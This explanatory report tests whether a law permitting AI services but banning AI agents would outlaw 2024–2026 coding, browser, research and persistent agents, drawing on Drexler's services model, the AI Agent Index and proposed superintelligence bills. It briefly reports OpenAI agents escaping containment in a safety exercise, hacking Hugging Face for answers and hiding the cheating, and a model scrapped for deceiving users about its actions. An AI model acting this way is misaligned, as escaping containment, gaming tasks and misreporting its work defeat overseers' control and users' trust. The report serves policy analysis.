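# Would a rule that permits AI services and bans AI agents outlaw today's coding and computer-use agents?

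## What is the proposed line between AI services and AI agents?

A services-only rule is a law that would permit AI services and prohibit AI agents. An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources in bounded time, such as a program that translates a contract into French. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, observing the results as it goes. The rule appeals to people who fear losing control of capable AI but want to keep most of its usefulness. However, many products that companies now sell as agents take a task from a person, finish it and stop, so they seem to fit both definitions. Whether a services-only rule would outlaw them depends on where the law draws the line, and existing proposals draw it in different places.

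### From a chatbot to an agent

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Software turns the user's words into tokens (whole numbers that stand for words or parts of words), the model produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns those back into words. By itself, a model does nothing else. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a manual page for its coding agent, likewise says that without tools, the company's models can only respond with text.

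Suppose a programmer has a bug to fix. With a chatbot, the programmer pastes in the faulty code, gets back a suggested fix, copies it into the file and runs the tests, returning with the error message if they fail. With a coding agent, the programmer types "fix the failing tests" and waits. In Anthropic's account of that request, Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. If the tests still fail, it can repeat the process. The fix may be the same in both cases, but the coding agent applies and tests it instead of leaving that to the programmer.

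This cycle, in which a model picks an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, is called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On each pass, the model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as list the files in a folder. The software executes any tool call, adds the output to the text the model has already received, and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call.

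Bolin says a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the record of past steps grows too long for the model to take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues the loop.

The harness is the software around the model that runs the agent loop and gives the model tools, memory and permissions. Much of the difference between a chatbot and an agent is in the harness rather than the model, although the model has to be good at using tools for the loop to accomplish anything. OpenAI publishes the source code of the Codex command-line program, including its harness. A ban on agents would therefore largely be a ban on fairly ordinary software around models that could stay legal.

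The same harness can also run in very different ways. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, sorts loops by what starts and what stops them:

- A turn-based loop starts with a user's prompt and stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information.
- A goal-based loop also starts with a prompt, but the user writes down what counts as done. Each time the model tries to stop, a second model checks that condition and sends it back to work, until it meets the goal or reaches a maximum number of turns.
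- A time-based loop repeats a prompt at an interval, say every five minutes, until the user cancels it or the work runs out.
- A proactive loop starts from an event or a schedule with no person present. Each task in it comes to an end, but the routine runs until someone turns it off.

All four are ways of using one product, Claude Code. A law that classifies products by name would have to treat it the same way whether it works on a bug for ten minutes while its user watches or checks a channel for bug reports every hour through the night.

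### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

The distinction between services and agents comes mainly from K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued against the view, then common in AI safety research, that advanced AI would arrive as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent. Such an agent is a single system that can do more or less anything, improves itself, and pursues its own goals in the world.

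Drexler's alternative was comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each perform some task and together cover everything an AGI agent could do. One of these services is developing new services. AI could still help improve AI, perhaps very fast, but it would do so through a research and development process with many parts, and no single system would need to rewrite itself.

The report's main example is translation. A superb translator would need to know chemistry to translate chemistry textbooks and a great deal about people to translate novels, but it would use all that knowledge to turn one text into another. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described such a system as a mathematical function from character strings to character strings, and thought it could be superintelligent without being an agent.

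Drexler's most important reason for thinking this arrangement safer concerns goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and more resources, because these help with almost anything. Drexler replied that this argument applies to goals with no definite limit in scope or time. A system that has to deliver a bounded result, and is penalized for the time and resources it uses, gains nothing by seizing more of them. Here he drew on another of Bostrom's theses, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, which would mean that even a highly intelligent system can have a small goal.

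The other reasons are closer to ordinary engineering. Developers who separate building a system from using it can test a stable product before anyone relies on it, and can limit what information it receives and retains. They can also have independent systems criticise one another's proposals, which is hard to do inside a single opaque agent. For large strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed, Drexler expected people to make the choice themselves and use AI to supply good options.

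Drexler offered the services model partly as a description of how AI development already worked and partly as advice to continue that way, not as a draft law. He suggested interim guidelines that would write down existing good practice and put little burden on developers. If services can do everything useful, he argued, developers have little reason to build a risky general agent, and a prohibition is less necessary. But he did not think these incentives would be enough. He expected someone to build AGI "unless actively prevented", and added a few lines later that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. A legislator could take the first remark as a reason to act and the second as a warning that a law would be hard to draft.

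The rule also differs from its source in covering agents in general, whereas Drexler contrasted services specifically with AGI agents. The glossary of LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discussed the report, likewise contrasts an AI service with an AGI that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. In the talk, Drexler said that "agent" has no sharp definition, and was inclined to use the word for a system best understood as pursuing goals, doing some planning and interacting with the world. Self-driving cars fit that description, and Drexler counted them among the services people want. By that usage, a coding agent that fixes a bug and stops can be both an agent and a service. A rule that permits only services needs two classes that do not overlap, and the work that popularized the distinction does not define such classes.

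### Why some people want a legal line

Lawmakers cite loss of control as their motive. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presented the bill as a way to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders also pointed to a recent incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the company to find answers for an assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

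The incident supports the fear, but it is an awkward example for anyone who wants to draw the line at bounded tasks. The agents had an assignment, which is about as bounded as a goal can be, yet the limit on the means they could use to complete it failed. Drexler's definition covers this because it requires bounded resources as well as a bounded result. However, the incident shows that a limit in a task's description may not hold in practice, so a law would have to say whether it requires a limit in the description or one that holds in practice.

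A second motive comes from the services model itself. Even if the world filled up with safe services, they would make it easier to build a dangerous general agent, as Drexler acknowledged, because a comprehensive collection of services includes the service of building one. One such agent, in the hands of a careless or hostile developer, might undo the safety of everything else.

Drexler answered that people could prepare defences before such agents exist. They could use very capable services to simulate contests between attackers and defenders, deploy well-resourced security systems, and monitor what untrustworthy actors are physically able to do. An agent that arrived after these preparations would not be the only highly capable AI system.

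The defence's weak point is that it needs a period in which powerful services exist but powerful agents do not, and it isn't obvious what would create one. If somebody can connect a service that makes plans to another that carries them out, and give both access to the internet, powerful agents may arrive almost as soon as the services do. A legal ban is one way to try to create that period, but it could work only if enough countries adopted and enforced it, since a general agent built elsewhere would pose the same threat.

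Two early critics gave reasons to doubt that the market would keep choosing services. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized *Reframing Superintelligence*, agreed that services would probably come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build it, and cited computer vision and language processing as fields where this kind of change had already happened.

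Richard Ngo (2019) objected that making each service more powerful makes it harder to ensure that the service is safe by itself, while making each one weaker makes it harder to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Today's products support much of this. Claude Code and Codex run one general model in a loop to do work that separate specialist systems might do under the services model. But Claude Code can also hand parts of a job to separate subagents that report back, which looks more like what Drexler describes.

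The objections both support and weaken the case for a ban. If agents work better, companies will build them unless something stops them, which is an argument for legislating. But a ban would then also mean losing whatever agents would have done better. The first half of Ngo's dilemma applies to permitted services too, since a sufficiently powerful service might be dangerous even though it never acts for itself.

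### The criteria and their legal status

Six criteria could serve as the line, and they differ a good deal in how close they are to being law.

The bounded-task criterion, taken from Drexler, would permit systems whose results, resources and running time are all limited, but it is a concept that nobody wrote as a legal test. A step cap would limit the number of actions in an autonomous run, which is the stretch between one human intervention and the next. A human-approval criterion would permit products that must ask a person before acting. A long-term-planning criterion would prohibit systems that make plans over long periods and choose among them by how well they serve a goal. The last three criteria come from academic work, and none is a bill.

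The fifth criterion would prohibit systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but allow those that lack any one of the three. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes it. The essay is by a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The sixth criterion is the set of traits listed in legislative bills.

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules. In Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from ControlAI,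 a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent systems, would prohibit developing, deploying and operating them. Both bills mainly target superintelligence, so their bans would reach today's agents only if the definitions turn out to be wide enough.

No country appears to have enacted a services-only rule, and neither bill is close to becoming law. The American bill had not passed into law by early December 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British one as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, as Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The British government will not support the bill, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were leaving room for narrower measures on national security risks.

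### How the test works

No statute is in force and no court has ruled, so the practical way to find out what a services-only rule would outlaw is to apply each criterion to real products. The test sample is the fixed list of products used for every criterion. It covers coding agents, browser and computer-use agents, long-running research agents and always-on personal agents, all released from 2024 to 2026. Because the list stays the same, if one criterion prohibits more than another, the difference comes from the criterion and not from the choice of examples.

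Each pairing of a criterion with a product gets one verdict: permitted, prohibited or unclear. Drexler's own examples illustrate all three under the criterion of bounded tasks. The translation system is permitted because its task ends when it returns the translated text. The learning system that Drexler imagined in the talk, let loose on the internet to make as much money as possible, is prohibited because no amount of money would complete its task. The verdict on the self-driving car is unclear. Each trip ends at a destination, but the car may be on the road all day, and the wording does not settle whether the task is the trip or the driving.

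The test is to read each proposal roughly as a court might, using the proposal's own definition of a term if it gives one and the ordinary meaning if it doesn't. What an author probably had in mind counts for little if the words mean something else. This is a harsh way to treat a concept like Drexler's, which was never meant to be read as law. An "unclear" verdict is therefore no criticism of the original report, but it matters to anyone who wants to turn the concept into a statute. A company that sells a coding agent has to decide whether to keep selling it before any judge has ruled, and if the penalties are heavy, an unclear verdict may be enough to make the company withdraw it.

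## Which products are tested, and what do they do?

The test sample has thirteen products in four groups: five coding agents, three products that operate a browser or a whole computer, two research agents and three personal agents that stay switched on. The test also includes two controls, code autocomplete and a chatbot without tools. Any services-only rule should permit both, so a criterion that prohibits either is too broad.

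This report tests a fixed list of products, but their makers keep changing them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record changes on 35 days between 14 August and 30 October 2026, and many of those changes altered what the company's agents can do. Knowing what a product can read, what it can change and what makes it stop is therefore more useful than knowing its version number. The verdicts apply to each product as it stood in early December 2026, or to its last version if its maker had withdrawn it by then.

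### Coding agents

Devin is the oldest of the five. The startup Cognition presented it as an AI software engineer in March 2024 and made it generally available that December. A user describes a job in a chat window, and Devin works on it on its own cloud machine, which has a command line, a code editor and a browser. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. OpenAI released Codex as a command-line program in April 2025 and as a cloud service a month later. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, previewed Copilot's coding agent in May 2025. A user assigns it a bug report or feature request, as they would a colleague, and it returns a proposed change to the code.

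Cursor, a code editor from the startup Anysphere, gained an agent in late 2024. SpaceX completed its takeover of Anysphere on 14 August 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. The product is much the same under its new name. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it keeps the agent harness that made Cursor popular, and Faisal (2026) reported in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* that SpaceX's own terminal tool now runs on that harness too.

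Grok Build can use models from other companies. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the terminal tool supports models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI's models also remain available for now, although OpenAI had planned to cut off access on 12 November. A single job in Grok Build may therefore combine SpaceX's harness with Anthropic's model, and a law against making agents would have to specify which company had made the agent.

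To use Codex, a programmer first connects a repository, which holds a project's code and its history, and sets up an environment with the tools the project needs. The programmer can then type a one-line request on a phone, such as "the export button drops the last row of the table; fix it and add a test". Codex Cloud, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, gives each task its own isolated workspace and keeps working while the programmer's computer is asleep. In that workspace, Codex reads the code, edits files, runs the tests and repeats the agent loop if they fail.

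When the loop ends, the programmer has a summary and a set of changed lines to review. The software that customers use doesn't change until somebody merges the new code into it. Claude Code on a laptop can affect more, because it edits the programmer's actual files and can run commands on the same machine, including commands that send data elsewhere.

Coding agents also do a lot besides coding. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes describe a feature from June 2026 that lets a Mac user demonstrate a workflow once and turn it into a skill for Codex to reuse. Codex can control other programs and the browser if the job needs it. Codex Security Cloud, which arrived in September, can scan repositories on a schedule and checks new code as it comes in, so nobody has to type a request for each scan. PPC Land reported that the Codex app has become the new ChatGPT desktop app. Because one verdict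 can't cover all these functions, each verdict in the test applies only to the function that put the product in the sample, which for Codex is writing code on request.

### Browser and computer-use agents

While coding agents work mostly with text, computer-use agents operate software designed for people, usually through screenshots. The model receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing some words. Software carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot.

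Anthropic was early to sell this ability, which it called computer use and released to developers as a public test version in October 2024. Anthropic supplied a model trained to operate a computer, and the customer turned it into an agent by providing the computer and writing the software that performed the clicks. Anthropic has since built the ability into its own products, beginning with a Chrome extension in August 2025.

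Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity, an AI search company. Its built-in assistant can read the open page and act on it, for instance by filling a shopping basket. Perplexity released Comet to its highest-paying subscribers in July 2025 and to everyone that October.

OpenAI's product has had three names. Operator appeared in January 2025 and used a browser on OpenAI's servers to fill in forms and place orders. ChatGPT agent replaced it in July 2025, adding a command line and the ability to write longer reports. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page states that this version is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, a mode of ChatGPT for longer jobs. OpenAI's browser, Atlas, was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, and its agent features moved into ChatGPT and Codex, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*.

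Users lost almost nothing in these withdrawals because OpenAI moved the function to a new product each time. A statute that listed Operator by name in 2025 would therefore have been out of date within the year. The sample counts Operator and ChatGPT agent as one product and uses ChatGPT Work to describe what that product does today.

OpenAI suggests using ChatGPT Work for tasks such as booking an appointment at a DMV, the American state office that issues driving licences. The user types something like "book me a licence renewal next week, any morning". The product opens the office's website in a cloud browser, reads the pages and finds the booking form. If the site requires an account, ChatGPT opens the login screen and the user enters the password and perhaps a security code, neither of which is visible to the model. The user can then leave it to work. It asks the user to confirm before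 it completes the reservation.

The booking adds an entry to somebody else's records, whereas all the changes in the coding job stayed in a private workspace until a person accepted them. A mistaken booking takes a slot from another driver, and the office has to deal with the mistake even though it never agreed to deal with an AI system. The task ends with the booking, though the browser may stay signed in to the website for later requests.

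### Research agents

OpenAI released deep research in February 2025 as a mode of ChatGPT. OpenAI's help centre still lists it, describing it as a tool for planning and researching complex questions and producing a documented report. A user might ask which European countries subsidize home heat pumps and how much each pays. The product may ask the user to clarify the question, or show a plan. It then searches the web, opens pages and documents, follows up on what it finds and changes its searches as it goes. When the model determines that it has enough information, it writes a report with references and stops.

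Deep research changes very little in the world beyond adding some traffic to the logs of the websites it visits and giving the user a document. From the outside, it resembles Drexler's translator because it takes in a question and returns a text. But it produces that text through the agent loop, and the user doesn't choose the steps. A definition based on how a system works and one based on what it does are more likely to give different results for deep research than for any other product in the sample.

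Kosmos goes further in the same direction. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, released it in November 2025. A scientist uploads a dataset and states a research objective. For up to twelve hours, Kosmos runs many agents in parallel, some writing code to analyse the data and others reading scientific papers. The agents add their findings to a shared record, which Kosmos uses to decide what to look into next. It then produces reports in which each statement links to the code or paper behind it. Kosmos leaves laboratory work to people, so its findings have no effect until somebody acts on them. But the objective can be much broader than a question about heat pumps, and the scientist may not know in advance what kind of answer to expect.

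### Persistent personal agents

A persistent agent is a product that stays active between requests and can start work without a new instruction. For this to happen, other software has to prompt the model. OpenClaw, whose code is public, uses a timer. Every half hour, unless the user changes the interval, it prompts the model to go through a checklist and see whether anything needs doing. If nothing does, the model replies to that effect and the software waits for the next interval. A new message from the user also prompts the model.

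The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot, and it took its present name in January 2026. People run it on their own machines with a model of their choice and talk to it through ordinary messaging apps. No company could switch it off for all its users, so it would be the hardest product in the sample to withdraw, even if the rule clearly banned it.

Large companies followed with versions for the general public. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers, and people message it in an app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta (2026), people can give Muse errands, such as sending an email or booking travel, or "big audacious goals", for which it helps them draw up a plan and then "advances the work on its own". *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse,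 emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) gave a yearlong exercise plan and setting up a new business as examples. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and returns when something has changed or when it needs approval, for instance to make a purchase. It can also make unprompted suggestions, such as a grocery list based on a recipe video the user saved on Instagram.

OpenAI introduced Dots three weeks later, on 29 September. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, put them in the same class as OpenClaw, Muse and Grok Bots. Each dot runs on its own cloud computer and uses the model GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of a report in the newsletter Platformer, OpenAI had just scrapped a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done.

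Platformer's Casey Newton tried a dot before the launch. The dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's document by finding the lease, looking at city websites and checking the budget.

At first, only subscribers to the more expensive plans could have a dot. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, when dots also became able to sign in to websites with stored passwords. Plus users in the United States can now also approve purchases inside ChatGPT. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

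OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes a good worked task, because the user types nothing to start it. The user has already created a dot, connected some accounts and set what it can do without asking. A few weeks after the user buys a television, the dot finds the same set on sale for $300 less. It checks whether the shop refunds the difference, tells the user, and starts a refund request once the user approves. If the shop pays, the user's bank balance goes up.

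The refund has a clear end, but the dot keeps running after it. It might then watch the user's internet bill for a price rise, which Keverenge gives as an example of a standing assignment. As with Drexler's self-driving car, this makes it hard to say what the task is. It is even harder with the television, because no one set a task.

Other products now do some of the same things. Since August 2026, OpenAI has let paying users set up tasks in ChatGPT Work that begin when an email arrives or when someone posts in a workplace chat. Users on the free plan can have three scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day. The user writes the instructions for each of these tasks in advance, whereas a dot can come up with a job by itself.

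### The two controls

Code autocomplete is the older control, which GitHub previewed in Copilot in 2021, four years before Copilot's coding agent. As the programmer types, a model reads the nearby code and suggests the next few words or lines. The programmer presses a key to accept them or keeps typing. The model cannot run the code or open another file by itself.

Since October 2026, Codex has had a related feature that predicts the user's next message to the agent. OpenAI designed it so that accepting a suggestion does not send it. If it did, a person could keep an agent working for an afternoon by repeatedly pressing one key, and it would be hard to call each press an instruction. The control covers only code suggestions.

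A chatbot without tools is hard to find on the market. ChatGPT was one when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Ortutay described chatbots as systems that can answer questions and retrieve information but take no action on the user's behalf, and even retrieval requires a search tool. ChatGPT now does much more than that. Users on every plan can connect it to their mail and calendar, and Pro subscribers can get answers from several agents that work on parts of a question in parallel, all in the ordinary chat tab. The control is therefore a language model with every tool switched off, rather than a particular product. A rule that permitted only this would permit much less than what most people now call a chatbot.

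### The AI Agent Index

The fullest public record of such products is a yearly survey by academic researchers. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. Tech Policy Press reported that it included 67 of them. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covered fewer systems but recorded more about each.

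They began with 95 candidates, which they found largely by having language models search for them, and kept 30. To get in, a system had to meet four conditions of agency:

- It can do most of a task independently, although it may rely on the user for critical decisions.
- It can pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant at least three tool calls on its own.
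- It can change things on a computer and choose its own tools.
- It can handle loosely worded instructions and adapt to new tasks.

A product also needed some sign of importance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion or 10,000 searches for its name. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill and suitable for general purposes. Staufer and colleagues declined to define "agent" and instead combined elements of existing definitions, which was sensible for a survey but gives legislators little to copy. Three tool calls is also a low threshold, since Codex can make hundreds for one request.

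The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all, such as the underlying model, the tools, the limits on autonomy and the safety tests. They used public information and did not test the products, so the results show what companies disclose, not how the agents behave. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on just four agents.

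Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy in the Index from Level 1 to Level 5, based on the user's role. At Level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work and makes the decisions. The user is a collaborator at Level 2, a consultant at Level 3, an approver at Level 4 and only an observer at Level 5. They placed chat assistants at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 and 5. Business agents were at Level 1 or 2 while someone was designing them, but often at Levels 3 to 5 once they were running, when a new email or database change could trigger them.

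Several of the tested products are in the Index. Comet's autonomy was rated at Levels 4 to 5, the highest in the Index, because users could not easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. ChatGPT agent ranged from Level 2 to Level 4. Within ChatGPT, ordinary chat was at Level 1 and deep research at Levels 3 to 5. A rule based on autonomy alone would therefore treat deep research much like Comet, even though deep research writes reports and Comet can buy things. It would also have to treat deep research differently from ordinary chat, although both are part of ChatGPT.

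The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, though the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the number as 198. The gaps were worst on safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. The researchers judged that thirteen agents showed frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. System cards, in which developers report a system's tests and risks, mostly covered the underlying model. Only ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had one for the agent. Claude Code was the only one of the 30 agents with information in all eight safety fields.

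These gaps would directly affect a regulator, because most criteria for a services-only rule depend on facts about the harness, such as when it stops and whom it asks, and companies have not published these facts for many agents. It would also be hard to tell from outside whether an agent was at work. The researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI for 21 of the 30 agents. Six agents identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

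The Index covers only part of the test sample. Its cutoff was 31 December 2025, before Dots and Muse existed. Staufer and colleagues also exclude tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but include Claude Code because people can use it for general tasks. Coding agents are the largest group in the sample, so the Index isn't enough to decide whether the rule would outlaw them.

### The test sample

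| Group | Product and maker | Release and later changes | What a user can ask for | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Devin (Cognition) | Preview March 2024; general release December 2024 | A described software job | Code in its own cloud machine |
| Coding | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Preview February 2025; general release May 2025 | Fixes, features and other jobs by command line | Files on the user's computer |
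| Coding | Codex (OpenAI) | April 2025; Codex Cloud since September 2026 | Fixes, features and code review | Files in a cloud workspace or on the user's computer |
| Coding | Copilot's coding agent (GitHub) | Preview May 2025; general release September 2025 | Work on an assigned bug report or feature request | A proposed change in a repository |
| Coding | Cursor, now Grok Build (Anysphere, now SpaceX) | Agent since late 2024; new name since 30 November 2026 | Fixes and features, with many agents at once | Files in the user's project |
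| Browser and computer use | Computer use (Anthropic) | Public test version October 2024 | Operation of a computer through its screen | Whatever the connected computer can reach |
| Browser and computer use | Operator, then ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | January 2025, then July 2025; neither still available; ChatGPT Work in their place | Forms, bookings and orders | Records on other people's websites |
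| Browser and computer use | Comet (Perplexity) | July 2025; open to everyone since October 2025 | Tasks on web pages | Records on other people's websites |
| Research | Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | A report on a complex question | Nothing beyond the report |
| Research | Kosmos (Edison Scientific) | November 2025 | Analysis of a dataset towards a research objective | Nothing beyond its code and reports |
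| Persistent | Dots (OpenAI) | 29 September 2026; on the Plus plan since 2 December | Errands, standing assignments and long-term goals | Connected accounts, websites and purchases |
| Persistent | Muse (Meta) | 8 September 2026, in the United States | Errands and long-term goals | Connected accounts, websites and purchases |
| Persistent | OpenClaw (Peter Steinberger; open source) | November 2025 as Clawdbot; present name since January 2026 | Errands and standing assignments | Whatever the user's machine and accounts can reach |
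| Control | Code autocomplete (for example, in GitHub Copilot) | Preview 2021 | The next few words or lines of code | Nothing until the programmer accepts |
| Control | Chatbot without tools (for example, ChatGPT at its release) | November 2022 | An answer in text | Nothing |

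## Does an agent that finishes its task and stops count as a service?

An agent that finishes its task and stops usually counts as a service under the bounded-task criterion taken from Drexler. A coding agent that fixes one bug and stops passes because it delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time, even though it runs an agent loop throughout. A persistent agent fails because nothing in its instructions marks the end of its work. The criterion would leave most of the test sample legal. But it doesn't separate services from agents, and which systems fail depends on what counts as a single task, which Drexler had no reason to settle.

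### Where the three bounds come from

The wording comes from the overview of *Reframing Superintelligence*, where Drexler observed that services typically aim to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". He defined services more loosely, as tasks performed to serve a client, which can be a person or another program. Shah turned the three bounds into a definition when summarizing the report.

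A rule that used the looser definition would ban only systems with no client. It would ban none of the thirteen products in the sample, since they all work for somebody. Shah's version might distinguish services from agents, so it is the one to test.

An agent that finishes its task and stops counts as a service only if its result, resources and time are all bounded. Drexler recalled a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made around 1990 that a machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Although one game of chess is a very limited result, the machine is dangerous because nothing limits the resources it can use. A time limit also helps, because a system that must finish tonight gains nothing from power it would acquire next year. However, Shah noted that grabbing resources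 would still make sense if they helped before the deadline.

### Three questions for a regulator

To apply the first bound, a regulator could read the instruction, whether someone typed it as a request or saved it as a scheduled task, and ask what will exist when the job is done and how an outsider would recognize it.

The second concerns how much computing power, money and access the job can use at most. Drexler noted that developers ordinarily limit a system's purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. Software for a self-driving car, for instance, drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. One could determine the job's limits from the plan's usage allowance, the bill and the list of accounts and folders the product can access.

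For the third, the regulator could ask when the product stops if nobody stops it. The harness settings should show any time-out, and the log should show when each job began and ended. A stop button is not enough, because it only helps if somebody is paying attention. ChatGPT agent, for example, let users interrupt or end a task at any time, as The Decoder reported.

Memory complicates the third question. Drexler pointed out that digital systems have distinct physical memory, so engineers can cleanly separate doing one task from learning across many. A translator that starts afresh with each document can't turn a thousand documents into one project. Shah, however, worried about systems that use external memory to plan while they run. Keeping notes shouldn't by itself disqualify a product, since a translator might reasonably keep a glossary, but notes can link a series of short jobs into one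 long job.

A product passes if it has a limit for every question, and fails if at least one is plainly missing. The verdict is unclear if the documents don't settle the matter.

### A bug fix and a healthy repository

Suppose a programmer asks Codex to fix an export button that drops the last row of a table, and to add a test. Codex returns a code change and a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, so even someone who doesn't know the project could check the result. Codex's resources are limited to the task's isolated workspace.

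The answer on time is the weakest of the three. The model decides when to stop, and if it can't get the test to pass, it might keep trying for a long while. A maximum number of turns, which Claude Code's goal-based loop can have, would prevent that. Even without one, the job has a natural end, so it is bounded in the ordinary sense of the word, and the rule would permit the agent.

The next day, the programmer types "keep this repository healthy". The agent, model, harness and permissions are the same, but the verdict changes to prohibited. "Healthy" is vague, because the tests might pass while the documentation is out of date, and somebody could always make the code a little faster. "Keep" is a bigger problem because it removes the end date, and without an end date there is no total for the resources.

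Other wordings fall between these two:

| Instruction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the export button and add a test | Permitted | One change, which the test can check |
| Fix every bug in this repository | Unclear | The job has an end, but nobody can tell when the agent has reached it |
| Make this repository healthy | Unclear | "Make" implies an end, but "healthy" doesn't define it |
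| Keep this repository healthy | Prohibited | No end date and no total for resources |
| Every night until 31 December, run the tests and propose a fix for any that fail, for at most $20 a night | Permitted | A defined result each night, an end date and a maximum cost |

If the last instruction starts on 5 December, it covers 27 nights and costs at most $540. For the rest of the month, the agent does much the same work as it would if told to "keep this repository healthy". On 1 January the programmer can paste the instruction in again with a new date. The criterion would then do little more than make a person renew the assignment from time to time. That may help, because people forget about software that runs by itself, but it is a modest gain for a law meant to prevent loss of control.

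Suppose the agent runs every hour, checks the code in the repository, perhaps proposes a fix, and stops. A company's lawyer could argue, without any rewording, that each run is a separate task. Drexler's text supports this. He argued that practically all useful tasks are naturally limited in scope and duration, and his examples included monitoring the quality of a service and upgrading it.

However, the same argument applies to OpenClaw, which by default goes through its checklist every half hour. If each check is a task, one of the most open-ended products in the sample counts as a service, and the criterion prohibits almost nothing. Courts tend to avoid readings that leave a statute with no effect. In ordinary speech, a night watchman's task is to guard the building, and each round is only part of that task. For the verdicts here, all the work done under one instruction therefore counts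 as one task.

This makes the verdict depend on how somebody uses a product, so the same copy of Codex could be legal in one use and illegal in the next. A law could make developers remove scheduling features, but that would achieve little for a command-line agent, because a customer could restore the feature with one line in cron, a program that has run commands on a timetable since the 1970s.

### Coding, browser and research agents

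The other coding agents meet the test for a service about as well as Codex. Copilot's agent has perhaps the most clearly defined result, a single proposed change. Claude Code on a laptop has the loosest limit on resources, but it has only the access that its user and the machine allow. All five pass when they write code on request. The scheduled scans in Codex Security Cloud would fail if nobody set an end date for them.

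OpenAI's browser agents used to be easier to classify. VentureBeat reported that Operator got a cloud browser for each session. In a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said that users started every agent task, but that agents should in future act without being asked.

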